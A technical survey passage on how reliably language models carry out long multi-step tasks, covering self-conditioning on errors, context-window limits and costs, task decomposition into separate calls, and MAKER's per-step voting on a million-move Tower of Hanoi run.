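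Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's horizon was so short, though, because horizon length depends only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the history contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when a model might otherwise recover or at least get the remaining steps right. An experimenter who counts only error-free runs won't see this effect.

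Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning may be one reason, because it rewards correct answers and so may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns may also have led it to treat each turn separately.

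The researchers read the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. This suggests that the models added up the values again from the words in the history. If so, the protection may not carry over to a model that works from its own notes, because the harness may have discarded those words and left only the total.

Gemma 3 models, which are not thinking models, still self-conditioned when they reasoned in writing. But they stopped reasoning when their earlier reasoning was removed from the context, so the researchers had to leave it in. The comparison therefore can't show whether thinking models avoid self-conditioning because of their training or because their old reasoning is removed.

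Shortening the history helped models that weren't thinking. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything that later turns need. Asking models to recheck the previous total before each turn helped less. Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

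### Several steps in one turn

The same study measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Thinking models managed far more than the roughly six steps that large non-thinking models managed when answering directly. The last column of the table uses the horizon formula to estimate how low a model's rate of uncorrected errors must be to reach that length.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Steps per error, by the formula |
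| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing is probably still about as large. A network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers also tested multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. Without written reasoning, no model could reliably multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

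The number of rules the model must choose from also matters. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had models simulate finite-state machines. In these machines, a rule for each state and action gives the next state. The prompt listed all the rules, such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", and the model received one action per turn.

Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 40 states and 2 actions, and the other had 2 states and 40 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of 100% on the first machine and only about 50% on the second, where a guess would be right half the time. They suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. Qwen3-32B's difficulty with a long table of rotations, described earlier, may have the same cause.

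On a smaller machine with 4 states and 5 actions, the models' performance collapsed when they had to process two actions per turn. Written reasoning recovered much of the loss because the models could write down the state after the first action.

A newer test shows that a model can carry exact values for much longer when tools do the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code. This takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to carry four numbers of up to ten digits from one call to the next. In the main set-up, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, but some of those were development runs that had been abandoned. The success rate is therefore between 20%, if all 71 count as failures, and 62%, if none do. A model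 that got each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 14% of runs.

Several of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. Success also collapsed when the harness removed the model's reasoning between calls. The MD5 model was still in the middle of a procedure between calls, and its earlier reasoning helped it track which step it was on. Thinking models did well on the running sum without their old reasoning because each turn was complete once they had given a total.

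### Recovering from a mistake

A running sum leaves out much of what makes real tasks easier or harder. Each turn has one right answer, the model gets no feedback when it makes a mistake, and one mistake fails the task. In office work or a software project, steps differ in difficulty, several plans may work, and people can often undo a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes progress on the sum as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. It may not even be necessary for a model that can use a program to do the arithmetic.

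The evidence for self-conditioning in real tasks is weaker. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder edits are more likely to fail both at first and on later attempts, so the first failure may not have caused the later ones.

Agents recover much better when something signals an error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after many attempts. They were worse at remembering details when no error message prompted them.

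Agents often make mistakes that show no sign until later. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer and identified the mistake that caused each failure. The mistake typically became visible 17 steps later. The study then had agents take over these runs at points up to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. The highest rates among six agents were 44.0% for noticing the mistake and 25.5% for completing the task in at least one of three attempts. These figures probably understate how often agents recover from mistakes in general, because the test only includes mistakes that an agent had already failed to fix.

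How well a model does a task is also a poor guide to how well it recovers from errors. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of a set of desktop tasks from the start but detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 46.7% when the researchers introduced a fault into the same tasks. Training on successful recoveries can help. When Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model this way, the share of errors it detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%.

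Models often have the information they need to notice a mistake but don't act on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that asking a model to correct its own work without outside feedback is unreliable and can lower accuracy. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were harder to spot.

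Once someone has found a mistake, the harness can go back to a point before it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context together with the state of its environment, so that the two still match after the harness goes back. This is simpler for a model that has only text, because the harness just has to restore an earlier set of notes.

A model that returns to an earlier state needs to know what went wrong, or it may make the same choice again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but that in 56 others the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore restores the earlier state but keeps a note of what went wrong. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

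### Setting up a long run

An experimenter should measure step accuracy both early and late in a run. In the ball problem, a short program can write out 200 correct steps and ask the model for the next one. It can then introduce errors into some of the earlier lines, leave the last line correct and ask for the same step again. A lower score at step 201 than at step 2 indicates that a longer history reduces accuracy, and a further drop when the history contains errors indicates self-conditioning.

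The late steps should be as hard as the early ones. In Serval's ledger test, Qwen3-8B had to recognise records it had already seen, and its error rate per step rose from 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But it got no worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps back. The extra errors came from records much further back and from new records that it wrongly called duplicates.

Showing that a model has high step accuracy takes many test steps. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent steps, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would give it a horizon of only about 230 steps. To show a horizon of about 7,000 steps, it would need roughly 30,000 steps without a mistake. Steps within a run aren't fully independent, so the experimenter should spread the test steps over many runs.

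When a run goes wrong, the harness should remove the faulty stretch and restart from the last state known to be correct. Deleting old turns while keeping a wrong total would only hide the source of the error. Serval showed this with a counter the model had to increase by one at each step. After the researcher added 10 to it once, the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. Every later step was correct by the usual measure of step accuracy, even though the count stayed wrong.

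The model should also write down its state at every step. In the ball problem, the state is the step number, the rule and the new positions. Serval placed irrelevant text before each message, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When the harness also stated the correct count before every message, there were no counting errors. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and a single reminder after the first error often failed to fix the count or fixed it only briefly.

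In that test, a program supplied the correct count. A model that writes its own state can make an error and then copy it forward, so it should also keep what it needs to work the state out again, such as the original list of rules and an earlier position it has checked.

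## Budgeting the context window

The rules, the checked positions and the model's written reasoning share the context window, so an experimenter must decide how much room each one gets. The window's advertised size is a poor guide for this decision because a model may stop using its input reliably long before the window is full, and each new token takes more computation to generate when more text precedes it.

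### How much fits

The largest windows in common use hold about a million tokens. The figure below for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Belcak and colleagues list the other figures.

| Model | Context window in tokens | Approximate English words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.7 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 | 256,000 | 192,000 |
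| Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 790,000 |

An English translation of *War and Peace* takes about 753,000 tokens, so it fits into the largest of these windows. But Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover only about half an hour of work at a computer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, the institute wrote that context windows had been growing 30-fold each year. That model already had a million-token window, so growth seems to have slowed sharply since.

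In one call, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input and writes at most 128,000, which together fill its context window. A model that writes six tokens for each rule in the ball problem would reach that output limit after about 21,000 rules, with less than a fifth of the window in use.

### How much the model uses reliably

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. It gave each model one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while that of GLM-4.7 with its reasoning switched off fell by 60.5%.

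Each score averages over all lengths up to its limit, so the drop at a million tokens is probably larger than these figures suggest. On the other hand, the harness cut out the middle of any input too long for a model's window, so some models lost points on text they never received.

The decline also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect at learning to classify items from examples, even when the scores included inputs of a million tokens. But its score for finding and linking eight related items scattered through a text fell from 85.0 to 49.7. A model with a long plan does something similar whenever it looks up a rule or an old result, so this kind of test is more relevant to planning than the overall score.

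Models also handle less context reliably when the task is harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models did well with 128,000 tokens of input, but their performance collapsed as the questions became more difficult. The study mostly limited output to 16,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens for reasoning.

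Some models lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models used evidence near the middle of the input least. Researchers had already described this weakness in older models as "lost in the middle".

Training a model for a longer context window may make the model worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared versions of the same models with different window lengths, such as Phi-3 with 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

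A model's earlier output can hurt its performance on the current step even when the two are unrelated. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a thinking model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of 64 unrelated multiplication problems, each a three-digit number times a two-digit one. The model solved them in order, with up to 49,152 tokens for the whole list. It got 46.9% right overall but less than 5% of the last few.

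Unanswered problems counted as wrong, but running out of tokens doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. In separate runs with a 16,000-token limit, the model reached the last group of problems about half the time, after roughly 11,000 tokens, and only 7% of its answers to those problems were correct.

Cao and Xie also had the harness cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens. The model got 74.0% right when it continued from the question and the last 256 tokens of its reasoning, and 87.5% when a program also told it which problems it had finished. The old text was therefore lowering accuracy, though not necessarily because of its length. It also contained wrong answers, which could have caused part of the decline through self-conditioning. The model is also small, and larger ones may be much less affected.

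*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps. It tested agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with the full history, a compressed history or a history padded with extra text. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36%. With padding, the odds fell at about the same rate, although success was lower throughout. With compression, the odds halved with each doubling. The study concludes that simply cutting the history is likely to backfire.

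The two results are compatible if the effect of shortening the history depends on which text the harness removes. A model multiplying a list of unrelated numbers needs to remember only its place in the list, but an agent whose next step depends on earlier ones can lose information it needs.

To find the reliable length for a task, an experimenter can place increasing numbers of correctly solved ball problems before a new 20-rule problem of the same kind. The total length at which step accuracy starts to fall is a reasonable limit for the prompt and new working combined. Using only correct solutions as padding keeps self-conditioning from affecting the measurement.

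### What long contexts cost

In the attention step, each new token draws on every earlier position, so generating a token takes more computation and memory as the text gets longer. Belcak and colleagues found that, for three open-weight models on rented hardware, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. When they ran several other models on a small desktop machine, the time per token roughly doubled over the lengths they tested.

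The price reflects only part of this. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles the input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. AWS's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $75 per million output tokens for the longer window.

The total cost can rise quickly over many calls. Suppose a harness adds 1,000 tokens to the history before each of 200 calls and sends the whole history every time. The last prompt has 200,000 tokens, but all the prompts together have 20.1 million, which cost about $201. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for cached input, which reduces the bill to about $22. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of ten million tokens because it was too expensive.

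The budget is the smallest of the three limits. If a model is reliable up to 32,000 tokens, each call has room for about 4,000 rules of the ball problem, since each rule takes two tokens and its working takes six. To continue, the model has to leave a note for the next call.

### How much a note can hold

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token can distinguish at most 100,000 possibilities. That is log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A note of 2,000 tokens therefore holds at most

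2,000 × 16.6 ≈ 33,200 bits

If a model records fair coin tosses in a note for its next call, each toss adds one bit, and no method can shorten every possible sequence. Once there are more possible sequences than possible notes, at least two sequences must produce the same note, and the next call can't tell which of them occurred. A 2,000-token note therefore cannot reliably record more than about 33,200 tosses. With 33,230 tosses, only slightly more, even the best possible code could recover at most about one sequence in 1,700.

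A real model would fall far short of this bound. To reach it, the model would have to use every string of 2,000 tokens as a code for a different sequence, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. If it writes one token for each head or tail, the note holds 2,000 tosses. If it writes a number from 0 to 511 for every nine tosses, and each number is one token, the note holds 18,000 tosses, but the model also has to convert every group correctly.

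Long tasks don't necessarily need long notes. For example, there are 120 ways to arrange five different balls in five boxes, one per box, so recording the current arrangement takes about 7 bits. Recording the step number in a list of a million rules takes another 20 bits. As long as the harness supplies the rules, a note with the arrangement and step number is enough for the model to continue from any point.

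Search can need far more memory. Ten blocks can be arranged in 59 million ways, so an exact record of which arrangements a model has already tried can take 59 million bits. A window of 1,050,000 tokens holds at most about 17.4 million bits. The model could instead try sequences of moves in a fixed order and write down only the current sequence. This takes very little memory, but the model would revisit many arrangements.

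### Why one window makes a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states, and its rules determine which state comes next. A model confined to one window fits this description, with the text in the window as its state. If the text outgrows the window, the model can use only the most recent part, so anything earlier no longer has any effect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the number of possible full windows is

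100,000^1,050,000 = 10^5,250,000

which is a 1 followed by more than five million zeros.

With greedy decoding, the same text in the window always produces the same continuation, so a run that returns to an earlier text will repeat itself forever. Since the number of possible texts is finite, every run must eventually stop or start repeating. Sampling can break such a loop, but it doesn't give the model more memory.

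A language model with a fixed context window is a finite-state machine, but so is a laptop with a fixed amount of memory, so this is no practical obstacle to planning. It does rule out claims that the model can solve certain problems for inputs of every length. For example, no finite-state machine can always check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones, because some counts will be too large for it to store. In practice, a model that can write a number with hundreds of thousands of digits will never meet a row too long to count. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this limit in their results on long chains of thought by letting the window grow with the problem.

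A harness that replaces the prompt with the model's notes lets the model take more steps but not retain more information, because the task and the notes still have to fit into one context window.

### Universal computation with a string outside the window

A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a language model can serve as the processor of such a computer if it works on a string that can grow without limit. The paper uses a Lag system, a type of rule system from 1963. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols of the string, appends the output its rules give for them, and deletes the first symbol.

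A small example shows how such a system can control its memory. It starts with four letters, one of them in brackets. The system reads the first two letters and appends a copy of the first, putting the copy in brackets if and only if the second letter has them.

| Step | Appended | String after the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | A B (C) D |
| 1 | A | B (C) D A |
| 2 | (B) | (C) D A (B) |
| 3 | C | D A (B) C |

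If the string is treated as a circle, the letters are still in the same order, but the brackets have moved one place left, from C to B. In the full system, a marker like this shows where a Turing machine is reading its tape. Other symbols record the machine's internal state, so the string contains everything needed to compute the next step.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They found a system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. Google has since retired that model, so other researchers can no longer check the result. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the test in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a version of Llama 4, whose weights are public, and a Lag system with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols.

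The system prompt lists every rule. An automated search revised the prompt repeatedly, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback, until Llama 4 with greedy decoding gave the right output for all 1,857 rules. Every call in a run consists of this prompt and two symbols covered by one of the rules, so the test includes every case that can occur. The model will therefore simulate the Turing machine correctly for any number of steps, as long as its output stays deterministic.

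Most of the rules append one symbol, which keeps the string the same length. Another 14 append two, which lengthens the string when the machine needs more tape. Without those 14 rules, the system could use no more memory than its starting string provides.

The string lies outside the context window. The model sees two of its symbols at a time, and the harness stores the rest, appends each output and moves the window along by one symbol. The string is therefore an external memory, and Lewandowski and colleagues write that the method needs no other. The result doesn't conflict with the finite-state argument because the string is the part of the system that can grow without limit.

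The procedure also differs from ordinary text generation, in which each new token directly follows the text the model has just read. Here, the output may go at the end of a string, millions of symbols from what the model has just read. The set-up is closest to condition 4, with a single file that the model reads from the front and extends at the end. But the model still applies the rules itself, because the harness makes no decisions about the task.

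Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result with untrained networks, whose random weights stayed fixed. They trained two other networks, one to encode the Lag system's symbols as inputs and one to decode the outputs. They tried three kinds of network, including one based on attention, with 30 random starting points each. When the vectors had 64 numbers, they found an encoding that produced all 1,857 rules every time. The random weights contain no information about the rules, so that information must come from the trained encoding.

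### Whether failures are failures of prompting

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, since every computable behaviour has some prompt that produces it, a model's failure to show a behaviour can in principle be blamed on prompt engineering. They apply this argument to published claims that language models can't plan, including the one by Kambhampati's group.

By testing GPT-4 on Blocksworld, Sel and colleagues showed that the prompt matters in some cases. No one could have predicted this from the universality result, because that result applies equally to a network with random weights. For the same reason, it can't explain why one model plans better than another.

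The models that failed in the published tests also had one finite window and no growing string outside it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists for that set-up. No prompt can overcome the limit that the number of layers sets on a single forward pass, or make a 2,000-token note record more than 33,200 arbitrary coin tosses.

Universality also doesn't guarantee speed. In the construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, moving the Turing machine's reading position one place to the left takes 2n calls to the model, where n is the length of the string. Moving it one place to the right takes roughly n³ calls, because the marker can only travel leftward around the circular string and the system needs many rounds to locate the right-hand neighbour. With 1,000 symbols, a single move to the right takes about a billion calls, or more than three years at ten calls per second.

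The proof also requires every call to be correct. If small differences in the hardware's arithmetic caused one wrong output per million calls, that single move would contain about a thousand errors, which the construction cannot detect or repair.

The largest omission is how to find the program. To make the Llama system solve a planning problem, someone would have to write a planning algorithm for the universal Turing machine and put it into the starting string. The model would then look up one rule after another, which a short conventional program with the same table could also do. The planning method would come from whoever wrote the algorithm. Lewandowski and colleagues recognise that finding a suitable prompt can be hard. They call how easily a user can get the desired behaviour "programmability", and argue that this is what training improves. Working out a plan from an ordinary description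 of a problem depends on programmability, so only tests on such problems can show whether a model can do it.

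## Dividing the task into separate calls

A harness can keep every prompt short by giving each part of a task to its own call. Each call then receives only the text for its part, so other calls can affect it only through the answers it receives from them. The hard part is dividing the task so that each call gets everything it needs.

### Factored cognition

The idea comes from AI safety research in the late 2010s, when the workers were mostly people. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a person who can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that developed the idea, describes a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies, who also have 15 minutes each. If each copy can hand out 100 tasks of its own, more than 10,000 workers contribute to the answer,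 and none spends longer than 15 minutes on it.

Ought uses the term "factored cognition" for any process that breaks thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. It wanted the tasks to be narrow and explicit so that machine learning could imitate them.

Factored reasoning replaces the people with calls to a language model. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* (2023), each subquestion goes to a separate context, and the model then combines the answers. One of the paper's example questions is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The subquestions are what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. The second subquestion depends on the answer to the first, so the harness can't send all three at once.

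The ball problem divides more neatly. The harness can work through the list of rules 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 in four calls, with this text going in and out of each:

| Call | Text it receives | Text it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split | Rule 1: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 3 5 4 1 2. Rule 2: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 2 4 5 3 1. Apply 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1. Write one complete question for each half of the list. | The two questions in the next two rows |
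| First half | Rule 1: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 3 5 4 1 2. Rule 2: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 2 4 5 3 1. Apply 1, 2, 2. Where do the contents of boxes 1 2 3 4 5 end up? | 1 2 5 4 3 |
| Second half | Rule 1: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 3 5 4 1 2. Rule 2: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 2 4 5 3 1. Apply 1, 2, 1. Where do the contents of boxes 1 2 3 4 5 end up? | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| Combine | First: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 1 2 5 4 3. Then: boxes 1 2 3 4 5 → 2 3 4 5 1. Where do the contents of boxes 1 2 3 4 5 end up after both? | 2 3 1 5 4 |

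The result is the same as when the model works through the six rules in order. The last call produces it with neither the rules nor the list in its context. For a longer list, the model could split each half again until the pieces are short enough.

The call for the second half starts without the balls' positions, so it has to trace all five boxes even if the question is only about ball A. This takes little work with five boxes. With ten blocks on a table, a call for the second half of a plan would have to allow for 59 million possible starting arrangements. In such tasks the calls usually have to run in order, each starting from the state that the previous one wrote.

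### What separate contexts make possible

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyse a model that can pause its work, write a question for a new call and continue when the answer arrives. The harness stores the paused text outside the context window. Because the stack of paused calls can grow without limit, the system is not restricted to a finite number of states, as a model confined to one window is.

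A model that can divide a task into nested calls, with a context of S tokens, can provably solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in S, provided S is at least the length of the input. If calls can nest only to a fixed depth, the model can do no more than one that repeatedly summarises its own work. The extra power therefore comes from deep nesting, which may have to be exponentially deep. Nesting does not help with reading the input, because each call still needs room for the part it must see.

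The same study trained three small networks to reproduce an exact search of Go positions on a 4×4 board. The networks were the same size and learned from the same searches. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the network with separate contexts reproduced the whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for one that could erase old reasoning and keep summaries, and 1.0% for one that wrote everything in a single chain.

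A possible reason is that a single chain leaves misleading clues in view. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an earlier result that happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data. A model that can see this result may learn to copy it, which fails on new problems. A separate call that receives only its own part of the problem can't see the earlier result, so it can't copy it. On problems like those in training, the single chain caught up with separate calls once it had enough data.

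These networks learned from searches that someone had already divided into calls, so their results don't show that a model can divide a task well itself. Separate calls also don't prevent mistakes. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, an early test of language models on nested arithmetic, found more mistakes as the nesting got deeper, and one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

### A million moves without a mistake

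*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the best-known demonstration that small calls can be made reliable. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't do long hidden reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

Each call made one move. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy, which works for any even number of disks, alternates between two kinds of move:

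- If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it was, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had taken disk 2 to the middle peg. The model located disk 1 on the left peg, moved it clockwise to the middle one and wrote out the new position, all in 256 tokens. The harness put the move and position into the next prompt and dropped the reasoning. The next call used that move to determine which half of the strategy to apply.

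For each move, the harness called the model until one answer had three more votes than any other. Each valid answer counted as one vote for a move and the resulting position as a pair. Every move therefore took at least three calls, and the whole task took more than three million. The first vote for each move came from greedy decoding, and the rest were sampled with a little randomness. All 1,048,575 accepted moves were correct.

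The harness also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had found that about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with something like one in a thousand shorter answers. In one long answer, the model wrongly treated disk 2 as movable from underneath disk 1. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the one specified by the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where voting risks choosing a wrong answer.

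The hardest move, at step 10,241, took 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model had read one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and tried to put disk 13 on that peg. Some wrong answers put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so the harness counted them as different answers. This happened to split the wrong votes, which made it harder for a wrong answer to win.

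### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers are less likely to outvote the right one.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Replacing every right vote with a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two sequences have the same length, but the first has k more factors of p and k fewer factors of 1 − p. It is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Every win for the right answer can be paired with a defeat in this way, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, this is

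voted step accuracy = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, the odds that a decision is correct are 99³, or 970,299, to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, this gives about 1.08 wrong decisions on average and a 34% chance of none. If p rises to 99.9% and k stays at 3, the chance of no wrong decisions is 99.9%. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Lead required | Perfect run if p = 90% | Perfect run if p = 99% | Perfect run if p = 99.9% |
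| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, multiplies the odds of choosing the right move by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99%. Three extra votes then keep the chance of a perfect run about the same on a task nearly a million times as long. A lead of four gives a 98.9% chance of a perfect run over a million moves, and a lead of seven gives about the same chance over a trillion. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, or 3.06 when k is 3 and p is 99%.

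### Why long calls make voting expensive

Voting works less well if each call covers many steps. Suppose a call covers m steps. All of them are right with probability p^m, and an answer that goes wrong somewhere will rarely match another answer exactly. Meyerson and colleagues assume one main rival, with probability (1 − p)p^(m−1), and treat everything else as wasted. The right answer and its rival together then account for a share p^(m−1) of all answers, so the expected cost of the task is roughly

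cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

where s is the number of steps in the task and c is the cost of generating one step. Since p^(m−1) shrinks exponentially as m grows, the cost rises exponentially. The next table gives the cost relative to one step per call, for the same required lead.

| Steps per call | Relative cost if p = 99% | Relative cost if p = 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
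| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 2.7 |

The cost hardly changes until m approaches the number of steps the model typically completes before a mistake. The formula also leaves out the cost of reading the prompt, which recurs with every call. Although one move per call is the safest choice, an experimenter whose model is right 99.9% of the time might therefore save money by asking for ten, if the longer answers don't make the model less accurate.

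### When voting fails

Voting on complete solutions is much older than MAKER and has helped less. If the answer is a list of a thousand moves and p is 99%, only about one attempt in 23,000 is right, so a majority won't agree on the correct list. Attempts can agree when the answer is a single number at the end of a long solution, but they may agree on a wrong number.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) measures this problem in competition mathematics. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

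N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. When ρ is 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, sounds like a good remedy but didn't solve the problem.

According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a vote over a very large number of samples from one model is right on exactly those questions where the correct answer is the model's most common one. On other questions, voting lowers accuracy. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, sampling until one answer leads by three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

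Different models can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

MAKER needed the correct answer to be the model's most likely one at practically every one of a million steps. A test before the full run gave some reason to expect this. gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. Still, a single position that the model consistently misread would probably have made the run fail, and requiring a larger lead in the vote would have made failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt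 between votes so that an unlucky phrasing doesn't affect every vote.

### What MAKER was given

The experimenters supplied the strategy, defined a step as one move, fixed the format of the position and set the number of moves. The harness rejected any position that didn't contain each number from 1 to 20 exactly once, so an answer that left out a disk was not counted in the vote. It didn't check whether moves were legal.

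MAKER is therefore a test of execution. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle and say they wanted to measure reliability over many steps. Its reliability is impressive, and providing a strategy can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Apple's study still failed at around eight disks with an algorithm in the prompt. Separating the moves and voting on each one made the difference, although Apple tested other models with a different prompt.

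The demonstration doesn't show that the method works on tasks without such a convenient state. A Tower of Hanoi position fits on one line, and the next call needs only that and the previous move. Correct answers to the same step are also identical, character for character. If each step were a paragraph of a legal argument, few answers would match, and the harness would need another model to decide which ones meant the same thing.

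### A model that calls itself on parts of its prompt

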